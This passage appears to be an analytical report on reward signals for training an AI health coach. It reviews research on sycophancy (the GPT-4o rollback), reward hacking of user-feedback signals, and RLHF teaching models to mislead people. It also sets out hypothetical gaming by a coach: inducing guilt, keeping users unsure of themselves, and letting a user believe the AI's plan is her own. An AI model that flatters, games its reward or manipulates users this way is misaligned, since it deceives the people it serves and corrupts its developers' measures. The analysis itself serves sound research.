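On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days after users complained that it flattered them. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree and flatter. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes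 OpenAI's further explanation that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers found the model slightly "off" before the launch. But users had rated it well in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups and compare the results, and OpenAI decided to go ahead because of those ratings. Users' approval therefore contributed to both the model's training and the decision to release it.

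This is OpenAI's explanation of its own mistake, and the company didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes. It does show that a leading developer used such a signal on a product with a huge audience and thought it had probably contributed to the problem. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Ruth's questionnaire is a long-term measure of this kind. Waiting eight weeks gives the pleasure of a compliment time to fade, but the developer still learns only what the user says.

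Researchers have since deliberately trained a language model on real users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies would receive a "love" reaction, and used its predictions as a reward alongside others for helpfulness and safety. In live tests, love reactions rose by 28%. The system also began to exploit the signal, so the researchers had to balance it carefully against the other rewards. The training was meant to increase love reactions, and the increase doesn't show whether the replies did people more good.

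Two studies with human participants address that question more directly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge a model's answers to reading and programming problems under time limits. After training on human preferences, the model was no better at the problems, but people accepted its wrong answers more often. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people. Those who received over-agreeable replies about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those replies as better and were more willing to use the model again.

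The second study is more relevant to coaching because a short conversation changed what people said they intended to do, and those people gave the model good ratings. But the study measured how willing they said they were to make up with someone, not whether they did.

### Change talk and the integrity code

Practitioners of motivational interviewing have spent decades drawing out statements of motive, and they hold that people are more likely to change for reasons they have voiced themselves. Change talk includes statements of desire, ability, reasons and need to change, and later of commitment and first steps. Its opposite, sustain talk, is what a client says in favour of staying the same. If Ruth tells a counsellor that lowering her blood pressure matters to her, a coder would record that as change talk, and the same sentence could count as an identified reason on her questionnaire.

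Researchers code sessions in two main ways. The Motivational Interviewing Skill Code classifies what both the counsellor and the client say, so researchers can calculate what share of the client's relevant statements are change talk. The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI) rates only the counsellor. A coder scores from 1 to 5 how well the counsellor cultivates change talk, softens sustain talk, works with the client as a partner and shows empathy, and counts behaviours such as questions and reflections. A counsellor can therefore earn a high MITI score whatever the client does after the session.

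Statements of motive would make a better reward if they reliably predicted later behaviour. *The Technical Hypothesis of Motivational Interviewing* (Magill, Gaume and colleagues, 2014) pooled 12 studies, mostly about alcohol and drugs, and found no reliable relationship between the amount of change talk and later outcomes (correlation 0.06). Sustain talk was a better predictor, and clients who argued more for staying as they were had worse outcomes (correlation −0.24).

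The same group's larger review, *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018), covered 36 studies. Clients with a higher proportion of change talk relative to its opposite, sustain talk, later showed less of the risky behaviour. The correlation was −0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the differences between clients. Change talk alone again did not reliably predict outcomes, while more sustain talk was associated with worse outcomes.

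These correlations come from sessions in which counsellors were already trying to elicit change talk. Some clients may have offered it out of politeness, which would help explain why it predicts so little, though the meta-analyses didn't test this. A coach under much stronger pressure to elicit change talk could weaken the correlation further. Sustain talk is the better predictor, but a coach rewarded for reducing it could succeed either by resolving a client's doubts or by making them awkward to mention.

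### Two ways to train a counsellor

*MIThinker* avoided this problem by leaving the client's reaction out of the reward. It started with 110 high-quality sessions from AnnoMI, a public collection of counselling demonstrations. A strong language model received each counsellor's reply and inferred the thoughts that might have led to it. With these thoughts as reference answers, a model with three billion parameters learned to write similar ones before another model composed the reply to the client.

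The first of the three parts of the reward is 1 if the thought has the required structure and 0 if not. The second is the fraction of six judgements that match the reference: the choice of strategy, and the client's belief, desire, intention, emotion and trust. A separate model trained on human preferences supplies the third, a score between 0 and 1 for how reasonable the thought is. A well-structured thought that matches on four of the six and scores 0.7 for reasonableness earns

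1 + 4/6 + 0.7 ≈ 2.37

Leaving clients out limits the model to imitating what good counsellors seem to have been thinking, and the references are guesses. Experts who checked a sample judged between 71% and 79% of the reconstructed assessments of the client's state of mind to be accurate.

The developers also use the client's statements to evaluate the system. Their success rate is the share of sessions in which the counsellor evokes a motivation to change in a simulated client. When GPT-4o wrote the replies, the rate was 46.8% with the trained thoughts and 31.5% with a plain instruction to use motivational interviewing. GPT-4o also graded the sessions on the integrity code's scale for cultivating change talk, and the average rose from 2.51 to 3.14. Human counsellors in the high-quality sessions averaged 3.95. Reinforcement learning added only 0.05 points beyond what the model had learned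 by imitating the reference thoughts.

*Rolling With Resistance* tested a different kind of training, which changes the counsellor's replies directly. It focused on replies to a client who argues against changing. A counsellor can fail here by confronting the client with warnings or unwanted advice, or by capitulating, which means dropping the subject to keep the client comfortable. A skilled counsellor acknowledges the client's view and keeps the possibility of change open. The researchers called these two skills relational attunement and goal persistence.

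Three openly available models were trained on pairs of replies to the same client. One reply in each pair was the skilled response, and the other confronted the client. A judge model then compared each model's replies after training with its replies before training on 142 passages of dialogue, with the source of each reply hidden. In the table, 50% would mean no change.

| Model | Confrontational replies before training | Comparisons won on goal persistence | Comparisons won on relational attunement |
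|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35% | 40% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 39% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 38% | 55% |

All three models became less persistent in all nine training runs. Only Qwen3 and Llama became reliably more attuned, so Qwen2.5 lost persistence with no measurable gain. In one example, a client said he drank five or six beers over an evening but not in quick succession. The original Qwen3 replied that this could still be binge drinking and asked how he felt about it. The trained version agreed that what mattered was how he drank, and dropped the concern.

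Training the models against capitulation changed neither attunement nor persistence, because they rarely capitulated. Nor does gaining attunement have to mean losing persistence. When the researchers instructed the original Qwen3 to respond in the skilled way, it won 81% of comparisons on attunement and 45% on persistence, which was not significantly below half. Persistence fell because of training against confrontation, and it fell further when the researchers loosened the penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour. With the loosest setting, the win rate fell to 26% on persistence and rose to 73% on attunement, though this was a single run.

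The judge model's verdicts on persistence warrant some caution. Three people with counselling training agreed poorly on it, partly because one counted pushiness as persistence. Still, their majority view matched the direction of the judge's verdict in 76% of decided comparisons on persistence and 71% on attunement.

The relative autonomy index could push Ruth's coach the same way. If the coach reminds her less and accepts her excuses, its reward could rise as her ratings of pressure and guilt fall, even if she stops walking. Whether this would be a failure depends partly on whose goal the walking is. *Rolling With Resistance* treats persistence as legitimate because clients in motivational interviewing choose their own goals, and it makes no claim about goals that someone else imposes. Ruth's doctor proposed her goal. If she considers it properly and decides against it, the coach respects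 her decision by letting the matter drop, but her questionnaire score wouldn't distinguish this from giving up too soon.

### What smokers reported after talking to MIBot

A study of MIBot, a chatbot for smokers, shows how such measures work with real people who have something to change. Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, wrote the chatbot's instructions with experienced clinicians and ran it on GPT-4o without further training. They recruited 106 people who smoked at least five cigarettes a day and paid them to talk with it. The typical conversation took 19 minutes. Participants rated, from 0 to 10, how important quitting was to them, how confident they were of succeeding and how ready they felt.

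| Average rating | Before | Straight after | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Confidence | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Readiness | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The researchers had chosen confidence as their main measure because earlier work linked it to quitting, and it rose by 1.7 points over the week. Importance rose less, but the increase was statistically significant. The difference in readiness after a week could easily have been due to chance. An automated version of the Skill Code classified 98% of the chatbot's statements as consistent with motivational interviewing. Change talk made up 59% of the smokers' relevant statements, slightly more than the 53% in a collection of high-quality human sessions.

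A rating taken a week later is better evidence than one taken as the conversation ends, and the gain in confidence had hardly faded. But the researchers had selected mainly people who rated their confidence at 5 or below, and people chosen for a low first rating tend to give a higher one the next time, even without talking to a chatbot. This probably accounts for some of the 1.7-point gain, and the study had no comparison group from which to estimate how much. Ali and colleagues also acknowledge that participants may have given the answers they thought would get them paid.

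The follow-up survey asked about attempts to quit and changes in smoking, but the published evidence for the chatbot comes from the ratings and the conversations. *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (Bak, Quan and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that, after talking to a chatbot, people who were undecided about their diet had stronger intentions to change it immediately. Their knowledge and perceptions stayed the same. If a developer trained either chatbot on the rise in these ratings, its reward would have the same structure as Ruth's but use a different question.

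### Clients with no life after the session

Training a coach takes far more conversations than 106 volunteers can provide. Simulated clients can supply them cheaply, without requiring vulnerable people to talk to an untested counsellor, but an easily persuaded simulation can make almost any counsellor look effective.

*CAMI* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2025) introduced the simulated clients that *MIThinker* later adopted. Its 38 client profiles are based on AnnoMI sessions in which a human counsellor had succeeded, so every client was someone the right conversation could persuade. A session ends when the counsellor or client closes it, when it reaches 50 turns, or when the client becomes motivated to change. In the last case, the simulation ends before it could show whether a client like Ruth would go out and walk.

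Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, measured how much the choice of simulation matters. They extracted 83 profiles of smokers from the MIBot transcripts, covering each person's background, motives, barriers and possible next steps. In an ordinary simulation, a language model receives the whole profile at once and plays the client. Their stricter version gives the model each motive or barrier only when the counsellor asks about it at a suitable stage. Poor counselling makes this client refuse to answer or end the session.

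Both kinds of client had sessions with three counsellors: MIBot, one instructed to be confrontational, and one designed to draw out motives. A session counted as a success if the client expressed commitment to a next step. A language model also scored each counsellor on the integrity code.

| Counsellor | Sessions reaching commitment, ordinary clients | Sessions reaching commitment, stricter clients | Cultivating change talk, ordinary clients | Cultivating change talk, stricter clients |
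|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontational | 89% | 0% | 3.94 | 1.06 |
| MIBot | 94% | 23% | 4.93 | 3.90 |
| Designed for drawing out motives | 100% | 99% | 4.90 | 4.94 |

With ordinary clients, a counsellor who did the opposite of motivational interviewing obtained a commitment in 89% of sessions. It also got a respectable score for cultivating change talk, although that scale is meant to rate the counsellor, not the client's readiness to agree. Rewarding a coach for commitments from such clients would do almost nothing to discourage confrontation.

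The stricter clients separate good counselling from bad much better, but a coach could also learn their rules. The counsellor that succeeded in 99% of sessions had access to the simulation's signals about the stage of the conversation, which no counsellor has with a real smoker. The stricter clients were also still unlike people. About 47% of their statements introduced facts that weren't in their profiles, compared with 55% for ordinary simulated clients and 7% for real smokers, whose profiles came from their own conversations.

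More realistic dialogue would not solve the underlying problem, because a simulated smoker has no change in motive for the developer to estimate, only a change in what the model says. When a real smoker says she will quit, she has motives for it, and the following months can provide evidence of them. Zhu and colleagues caution that their simulation evaluates counsellors and does not measure outcomes for patients.

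A developer could extend the simulation by having the model also describe what the client does in the following months, but someone would have to decide how strongly the client's motives affect that behaviour. Williams and colleagues made a similar decision in their action-advice setting, where simulated users who took the harmful action had a good experience and tended to give higher ratings afterwards. The researchers call that setup unrealistic, and it determined which advice the training rewarded. If Ruth's developer likewise assumed that people who give autonomous reasons keep walking, every coach that led clients to give such reasons would appear to keep them walking.

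## Whether behaviour after the coach withdraws is a better signal

A simulated smoker keeps her promise only if the developer writes the simulation that way, but Ruth's walking is real behaviour, and a watch can record it whatever her reasons. A developer who distrusts the questionnaire could therefore switch the coach off after eight weeks and reward it for how much Ruth walks afterwards. This would measure persistence after withdrawal, which means continuing the behaviour once the coach, its prompts and its monitoring are gone. A coach rewarded this way would gain nothing by teaching Ruth to give better answers on the questionnaire, unless doing so also led her to walk more after it was switched off.

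### The free-choice period

Psychologists have measured motivation in a similar way since the early 1970s. Many of their experiments end with a free-choice period, when nobody asks or rewards the participant to continue a task, and the experimenter records how long the participant spends on it. *Competitively Contingent Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (Vansteenkiste and Deci, 2003) describes the usual procedure. A student has been solving puzzles in a laboratory, perhaps for money. The experimenter leaves her alone with more puzzles and some magazines, and she assumes that nobody will know what she does or ask her to solve any more. The experimenter measures her intrinsic motivation by the number of seconds she spends on the puzzles.

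Many experimenters also ask her how much she enjoyed the puzzles, but she may guess which answer the person asking hopes for. When she picks up a magazine, as far as she knows, she isn't telling anyone anything. She also has to give up the chance to read if she carries on with the puzzles, while she can rate them highly without giving up anything.

The results depend on the measure. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999), by Deci, Koestner and Ryan, pools 128 studies of whether rewards such as money weaken intrinsic motivation. The table gives the effects as d, the difference between rewarded and unrewarded participants in standard deviations.

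| What people had to do for the reward | Effect on free-choice behaviour | Effect on self-reported interest |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the activity (engagement-contingent) | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Finish it (completion-contingent) | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| Do it well (performance-contingent) | −0.28 | No significant fall |

If both measures follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.40 means that about 66% of unrewarded participants spend more time on the activity than the average rewarded participant. For an effect of −0.15, the figure is 56%. An experimenter who only asked about interest would have seen much less of the harm, and none when the rewards were for good performance.

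This doesn't prove that behaviour is the more accurate measure. Some experiments used only one of the two, so the columns may cover different studies, and a noisier measure gives a smaller d even when the underlying effect is the same. But Vansteenkiste and Deci offer a plausible explanation for the last row. People who are rewarded for doing well learn that they are good at the activity, which is pleasant, so they keep rating it as enjoyable. They also come to do it for the reward, and no longer start it on their own.

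Their own experiment, with 80 students in five groups, found this split. Four of the groups believed they were racing someone in the next room to solve puzzles for $3, though the room was empty. The experimenter told two of the groups that lost that they had still done better than 70% of earlier participants, and he promised one of those two groups $3 for it. Afterwards, the paid students showed less intrinsic motivation in the free-choice period than those who had received only the feedback, but they reported just as much enjoyment. A coach that made Ruth feel competent could likewise raise her ratings of enjoyment without making her more likely to walk after it withdrew.

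Researchers still dispute the effect of rewards. Critics who reanalysed the same literature found that rewards for dull tasks increased free-choice activity, and a brisk walk was dull for Ruth on the first day. But both sides use behaviour in the free-choice period to measure motivation.

### When people persist out of guilt

Ruth is unlikely to find walking as absorbing as a puzzle. Internalization concerns activities that people take on because they are important, so a test of it needs a task with little appeal of its own. In *Facilitating Internalization*, Deci, Eghrari and colleagues (1994) had participants press a key whenever a random dot of light appeared on a computer screen. The researchers varied whether participants heard a meaningful reason for the task, whether the experimenter acknowledged how they might feel about it, and whether the instructions conveyed choice or pressure.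 All three kinds of support led people to do more of the task later, when they were free to choose whether to continue.

The participants also rated how much choice they had felt, how important the task was to them and how much they enjoyed it. In the supportive conditions, those who did more of the task later tended to give higher ratings on all three. In the controlling conditions, those who did more tended to give lower ratings. In their later review, Deci and colleagues interpret the first pattern as integration and the second as introjection, in which people act out of guilt or a need to prove themselves.

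Suppose two coaches each have 100 users, 60 of whom are still walking months after the coaching ends. Among the first coach's users, those still walking average 6 out of 7 for autonomous reasons, and those who stopped average 4. Among the second coach's users, those still walking average 3, and those who stopped average 5. Both coaches earn the same reward for persistence, even though the second coach's users who kept walking want to walk less, on average, than those who stopped.

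The negative correlation is indirect evidence of guilt, since it comes from ratings of choice, importance and enjoyment. It also describes a group, so it can't show whether any one of the second coach's walkers loves walking. The developer turned to behaviour to avoid relying on people's answers, but the evidence that separates the two patterns comes from those answers.

Ryan, Koestner and Deci studied this problem in three experiments published in 1991. In some conditions, they led participants to feel that their worth depended on their performance, a state they call ego involvement. When these participants were told they had done well, they spent less of the free-choice period on the task than other participants did. When the feedback didn't confirm that they had done well, they spent more. In either case, they didn't report the interest and sense of choice that go with intrinsic motivation.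 They seem to have kept going to prove themselves, and to have stopped if they had already been told they had done well.

Vansteenkiste and Deci explain why an experimenter can't easily avoid this problem. She can convincingly announce that there is no more money to earn, but she has no comparable way to announce that a student's self-worth no longer depends on the puzzles. In Ruth's case, the developer can turn off the reminders and delete the app, but any guilt the coach has taught her remains, so persistence alone cannot distinguish integration from introjection.

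The 1991 results also suggest how a coach might exploit this. If people whose self-worth is at stake persist most when they are unsure whether they have done well enough, a coach rewarded for persistence has an incentive to leave them unsure. It could praise Ruth sparingly in the last two weeks and mention how many people slip back. It is unknown whether such doubt would last for months, because the free-choice periods in these experiments took place in the laboratory, soon after the feedback.

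One refinement uses behaviour alone. In a 1996 study that Vansteenkiste and Deci describe, Reeve and Deci measured free time spent on puzzles the participant had already tried separately from time spent on new ones. They reasoned that an interested person looks for something new, while a person trying to repair her self-esteem goes back to the puzzles she failed. In the 2003 experiment, students who had lost the race did spend more time on the old puzzles than students who had won or hadn't competed. A rough equivalent for Ruth might be whether she tries new routes or makes up every missed walk at the weekend. But a contented person can also like a fixed route, and if the reward depended on variety, the coach would have a reason to suggest new routes.

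A longer wait might also help. Among the competitive swimmers mentioned earlier, introjection no longer predicted who was still swimming after two years. If guilt wears off faster than conviction, two years of walking would be better evidence of integration than six months. But the swimming result is a single finding from a sport in which coaches, team-mates and races keep up the pressure, so it is weak evidence of how long Ruth's guilt would last on its own.

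### Goals that an AI system wrote

Two experiments from 2026 are closer to Ruth's situation because both looked at what people did about their own goals two weeks after interacting with an AI system. The AI system did harm in the experiment that found the larger effect.

Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) recruited 470 American adults who had not yet made a New Year's resolution for *Optimized but Unowned*. Everyone wrote a reflection of at least 100 words on the past year. Participants in one group then each wrote three personal goals of 30 to 50 words. Those in the other group each received three goals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had written from their reflection, and retyped them word for word so that both groups did some typing. All the goals were supposed to be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound (SMART).

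| Measure | Own goals | AI-written goals |
|---|---|---|
| Quality on the checklist, rated by another AI model (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Feeling that the goals were one's own (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Acted on two or more goals within two weeks | 72.8% | 46.6% |
| Average number of goals acted on, out of three | 1.95 | 1.43 |

Human raters who judged 90 of the goals agreed that the AI-written ones were better formed. People who had written their own goals also remembered them more accurately, even though the AI-written goals contained more numbers and deadlines.

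A developer who relied on a quality score for the coach's output would have picked the wrong group. The feeling of ownership was a better predictor. Chi and colleagues estimate that it accounted for 32% of the difference in whether people acted, with a wide margin of error. They argue that the direction of cause and effect is clear because people rated their ownership before they had a chance to act. This timing does rule out the possibility that acting on a goal created the feeling of owning it, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. For example, a goal to ring one's sister on Sundays may both feel like one's own and be easy to do because it fits one's life.

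Participants in this study reported their own behaviour. They answered yes or no to whether they had taken at least one concrete action towards each goal, and described the action if they said yes. Someone who wrote her own goal might be more likely to count a walk to the shops as progress towards it than someone who never felt the goal was hers. Only 332 of the 470 participants came back to answer, though the two groups returned at similar rates. The difference between 72.8% and 46.6% is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but it might have been smaller if a fitness watch had recorded the behaviour.

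Chi and colleagues also found that the loss of ownership was greatest among people who generally doubted their own abilities. They point out that these people are probably the most inclined to ask an AI system for help. A coach rewarded for persistence should in principle learn to let such users write their own plans, which would be better than handing them plans.

Worse, the coach could also learn to let Ruth believe that its plan was hers, as in the earlier example of a coach that refers to "your plan". The participants knew that an AI system had written their goals, but if ownership makes people act, Ruth's false belief could lead her to walk more. The watch would record real walks, so the coach would be changing what she does and not only how she answers the questionnaire. Her motive would also have changed, but it would rest partly on a mistake about where the goal came from. A reward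 for persistence doesn't penalize that mistake and may encourage it.

### A coach that makes people feel accountable

In the preprint *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) tested Leon, a coach that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model and helps people write their goals. They randomly assigned 517 employed adults in Britain and the United States to set three career goals in one of three ways. Some talked with Leon for about 22 minutes, others answered written questions on much the same topics, and the rest just typed in their goals. Two weeks later, participants rated statements such as "I have made a lot of progress toward my goal" from 1 to 7.

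| | Leon | Written questions | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress after two weeks | 3.45 | 3.34 | 3.02 |
| People analysed | 107 | 111 | 105 |

Leon's users reported more progress than people without support (d = 0.33). They did not report significantly more progress than people who answered the written questions, so the conversation itself may have added little.

Schimpf and colleagues measured two things that might explain any progress. The first was self-concordance, which they calculated from people's reasons for each goal, using an unweighted version of the relative autonomy index. The second was accountability, people's feeling that the system would hold them to their goals. Leon raised accountability compared with the written questions (d = 0.43) and with no support (d = 0.68). Self-concordance was about the same in all three groups, and it didn't predict how much progress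 people reported.

The paper's title goes somewhat further than these results. Schimpf and colleagues found that feeling accountable explained a statistically significant part of the difference between Leon and the written questions, but the difference as a whole was not statistically significant. Leon clearly did better than no support, but neither accountability nor self-concordance explained a significant part of that effect. The researchers also did not randomly vary how accountable people felt. The safest conclusion is that the conversation made people feel accountable to Leon, and that people who felt more accountable reported more progress.

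Leon sent no messages during the two weeks, but it had invited users to a later check-in, so they had reason to expect that someone would ask how they were getting on. Working because someone will ask is external regulation. A developer who only silenced the coach, and then counted two weeks of walking as internalization, could be rewarding it for walking that users did because they expected a check-in. To use persistence as a signal of internalization, the developer has to remove that expectation as well.

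The self-concordance result fits the theory poorly, though two weeks may be too short to test it. Schimpf and colleagues suggest that people's reasons matter more over months, once the initial momentum has gone. Unlike Ruth, everybody in the study chose their own goals, and Schimpf and colleagues also note that this left the coach little room to make the goals more autonomous.

Both experiments measured behaviour by asking participants about it, whereas an older study had other people rate it. Williams and Deci followed medical students through a course on interviewing and, five months after it ended, asked them to do another interview, this time with someone playing a patient at risk of heart disease. According to Deci and colleagues' review, the students with more autonomous reasons for learning at the end of the course received higher ratings for centring the interview on the patient.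 Five months is a long interval, but Williams and Deci had not randomly assigned the students to different kinds of teaching, so students who already cared about patients could have both given autonomous reasons and interviewed well. The students also knew they were doing an interview, so the study tested what they could do when asked more than what they chose to do on an ordinary ward.

### Paying the coach for persistence

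Suppose the developer goes ahead anyway. The coach works with Ruth for eight weeks, then has no contact with her for 26 weeks. Its reward is her weekly minutes of brisk walking in the last four of those 26 weeks. A coach can no longer earn the reward just by teaching her the wording of the questionnaire, but the new reward creates other difficulties.

Behaviour after the coach withdraws is a slow signal. A round of training takes 34 weeks, so ten rounds would take about six and a half years, compared with a year and a half for ten rounds rewarded on the questionnaire. The developer could test many versions of the coach side by side, but she can't improve on the best one until she has its users' results. By the end of the ten rounds, the underlying language model would probably be obsolete, and its replacement might respond differently to the same training.

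The reward is also hard to trace back to anything the coach did. If Ruth has 40 conversations with it, and the coach writes ten replies in each, a single number has to be divided among 400 replies. One good question in week three might add three minutes a week to a typical user's walking half a year later. If users' weekly walking has a standard deviation of 90 minutes, the usual formula for comparing two groups gives

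people needed per group = 15.7 × 90² / 3² ≈ 14,000

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the conventional threshold. Training doesn't need a significant result for every question, but its adjustments would be subject to the same noise. Whole styles of coaching might differ by 20 minutes a week, and for those about 320 people per group would be enough. The developer could thus learn which of a few coaches to keep long before she could train one reply by reply.

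To reward the coach sooner, the developer could use data from earlier users to train a model that predicts from the first eight weeks who will still be walking after 34 weeks, and reward the coach for the prediction. But much of what happens in those eight weeks is conversation, so the coach could raise the prediction by getting Ruth to talk like people who tend to continue. The developer would still have a score that can rise without any change in Ruth's motive.

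#### People who disappear

Some users will delete the app or stop wearing the watch. If the developer counts only those who still send data, the coach's score can rise when people who would have stopped walking drop out. Suppose 40 of 100 users will keep walking. If 30 of the others leave the study because the coach irritates them, the rate of persistence rises from 40% to 57% without anyone walking further. Schimpf and colleagues had a mild version of this problem. Their written questions made people wait at least 20 minutes before going on, and 53 people in that group abandoned the first session. Those who stayed may have been unusually patient, which might have made the questions look more effective in the comparison with Leon.

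Counting everyone who disappears as a failure removes this incentive, but it is unfair to a coach whose users walk happily without a watch. How missing people are counted can change the result a great deal. Suppose Chi and colleagues' two groups began at the same size. If nobody who failed to return had acted on two goals, the figures become about 52% for people with their own goals and 32% for people with AI-written ones, so the conclusion still holds. If instead all the missing people with AI-written goals had acted on two, and none of the missing people with their own goals had, the order reverses, to 52% against 63%. That extreme case is far-fetched, but with three in ten people missing, the data can't rule it out.

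#### Walking for other reasons

Ruth might still be walking half a year later because she always puts her shoes on after breakfast. This habit requires neither guilt nor conviction, and it still helps her blood pressure. That is a good result if the developer only wants Ruth to keep walking. But the reward is inaccurate if the developer claims to be rewarding internalization, because a coach could earn it by attaching the walk to breakfast without ever discussing why Ruth might want to walk.

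Circumstances can change as well. Ruth may get a dog, hurt her knee, or move to a street with no pavement. These events have nothing to do with the coach and average out in a large enough group, but a change that affects everybody at once, such as winter, doesn't. Eight weeks of coaching that begin in September are tested in April or May, while eight weeks that begin in March are tested in October or November. The developer therefore needs a comparison group without the coach over the same months.

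A more troubling problem is that the coach can set up other prompts before it withdraws. It could put a daily walk in Ruth's calendar for the next five years, set an alarm on her phone, or persuade her to ask her sister to check up on her every evening. The developer can delete the calendar entries and the alarm, but can't remove the sister's check-ins. It also isn't obvious that the developer should, since a friend who expects you at the corner at eight is one of the better reasons to go out. In the theory's terms, though, the sister's questions have replaced the coach's reminders, and Ruth's walks depend on them in the same way.

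Guilt is the one arrangement that no one can delete when the coach withdraws. The earlier argument from incentives applies here too, with guilt in place of changed answers. If the coach can add 20 minutes a week more easily by making Ruth ashamed of missing walks than by helping her find a reason she believes in, training on persistence pushes it towards shaming her. In this respect the developer has made things worse by switching from answers to behaviour, because the relative autonomy index subtracts points for guilt that Ruth reports, whereas a persistence score adds points for guilt that keeps her walking.

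#### People who are right to stop

Ruth might decide against the walks after thinking it through. Perhaps her doctor finds a medicine that controls her blood pressure, or she would rather spend the half-hour with her grandchildren and cut down on salt. A coach that helped her reach this decision did its job, but it would score worse on persistence than a coach that kept her walking through a knee injury.

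Schimpf and colleagues asked people in their trial to set career goals, but about 40% of the goals that Leon's users set had nothing to do with their careers, compared with 13% among people without support. The researchers had instructed Leon to follow the priorities that users considered most important, so counting only progress at work would have penalized Leon for following its instructions. They instead measured progress on whichever goals people had chosen, and acknowledge that the result is therefore not a test of career coaching.

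Ruth's developer could likewise count any exercise, such as swimming, instead of only walking. That would allow for a change of method, but not for a decision to stop exercising. To learn whether Ruth gave up for a good reason, someone has to ask her, and if the reward excused everyone who gave a good reason, the coach would learn to supply one. The developer can limit the damage by keeping the reward for persistence small, or by excluding people whose doctors have withdrawn the advice. She can't eliminate it, because walking data alone don't show whether someone failed to keep going or decided to stop.

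### A withdrawal test for Ruth's coach

These problems are much less serious if the developer tests only once whether a finished coach has a lasting effect, and doesn't train on the result. She could use the following design, which nobody appears to have run on an AI coach for exercise.

The participants are people like Ruth, whose doctors have told them to walk and who don't particularly want to. For the first two weeks, they wear a watch that records movement but displays only the time. The developer then randomly gives two-thirds of them the coach. The rest get the same app, with the same activity plan and step counter but no coach. Comparing the coach with nothing would give it credit for the effects of the plan and the counter. The Bloom trial avoided this problem in the same way.

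After eight weeks, the developer draws lots again to decide which half of the people with the coach will lose it. The people without a coach lose their app on the same day. For everyone who loses either one, the app cancels its reminders, removes its calendar entries and notifies them that nobody will ask about their walks again. The coach must not receive the assignments in advance, or it could prepare people differently.

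The withdrawal lasts 26 weeks, long enough for the seasons to change and most of the novelty to wear off, and far longer than the two weeks in either of the 2026 experiments. In an experiment by Grolnick and Ryan that Deci and colleagues review, ten- and eleven-year-olds who expected a graded test on a text at first remembered more of its facts than children who expected only to be asked how interesting it was. A week later, the advantage had gone. A test on the day the coach withdraws could similarly mislead the developer by measuring an effect that soon fades.

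The outcome is the average weekly minutes of activity at least as strenuous as a brisk walk, recorded by the watch in weeks 23 to 26 after withdrawal. The developer counts everyone in the group she assigned them to, including those who never opened the app. For people with no watch data, she reports the result under several assumptions, for instance that they had returned to their activity level from the first two weeks.

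The watch is a weakness because Ruth knows she is wearing it, while participants in the laboratory believe that nobody is looking. Recording her movements for more than eight months without telling her would be wrong. The developer can get her consent at the start, promise that neither her doctor nor the coach will see her data, and then leave her alone. Any remaining effect of being watched applies to all three groups and largely cancels out in the comparison, unless eight weeks of coaching made people more anxious to impress whoever reads the data.

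Detecting a difference of 20 minutes a week, with the same standard deviation of 90, requires about 320 people per group at the end of the test. If 30% drop out, as in Chi and colleagues' study, the test needs about 450 per group at the start, or roughly 1,360 in all, compared with 54 in the Bloom trial. A company with a popular app could recruit 1,360 people in a few weeks, while a university laboratory would need a large grant.

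The table shows how the developer might interpret some possible results. The minutes are invented.

| App without coach, then nothing | Coach, then nothing | Coach throughout | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 100 | The effect lasts, and people no longer need the coach. |
| 60 | 60 | 100 | The coach works only while it is there. |
| 60 | 45 | 100 | People have come to depend on the coach and do worse for having had it. |
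| 60 | 80 | 100 | Part of the effect lasts. |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | The coach makes no difference that the app alone doesn't. |

The developer needs the group that keeps the coach to tell the second row from the last. Without that group, the developer would see 60 minutes in both remaining groups and could not tell whether the coach had never worked or had stopped working when it was withdrawn. The third row would be the most damaging for a product that claims to produce internalization, and a developer who followed users only while they had the app would mistake it for success.

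A guilt-inducing coach could produce the first row too. The developer could extend the recording to two years for people who agree, in case guilt fades sooner than conviction, or have someone unconnected with the coach ask them why they still walk. If she did see the first row, she would know that the coach had changed more in these people than their answers, and that the effect had lasted half a year after the last message.

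## Other signals, and measuring without rewarding the measure

A withdrawal test takes 34 weeks, and it can't show whether users walk because they believe in walking or because they feel guilty. The developer of Ruth's coach has five other signals to choose from.

| Signal | What it observes | How a coach could raise it without changing a motive | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between report and behaviour | Whether users with more autonomous answers also walk more | Teach autonomous answers only to users who already walk a lot | Watches and questionnaires for hundreds of users |
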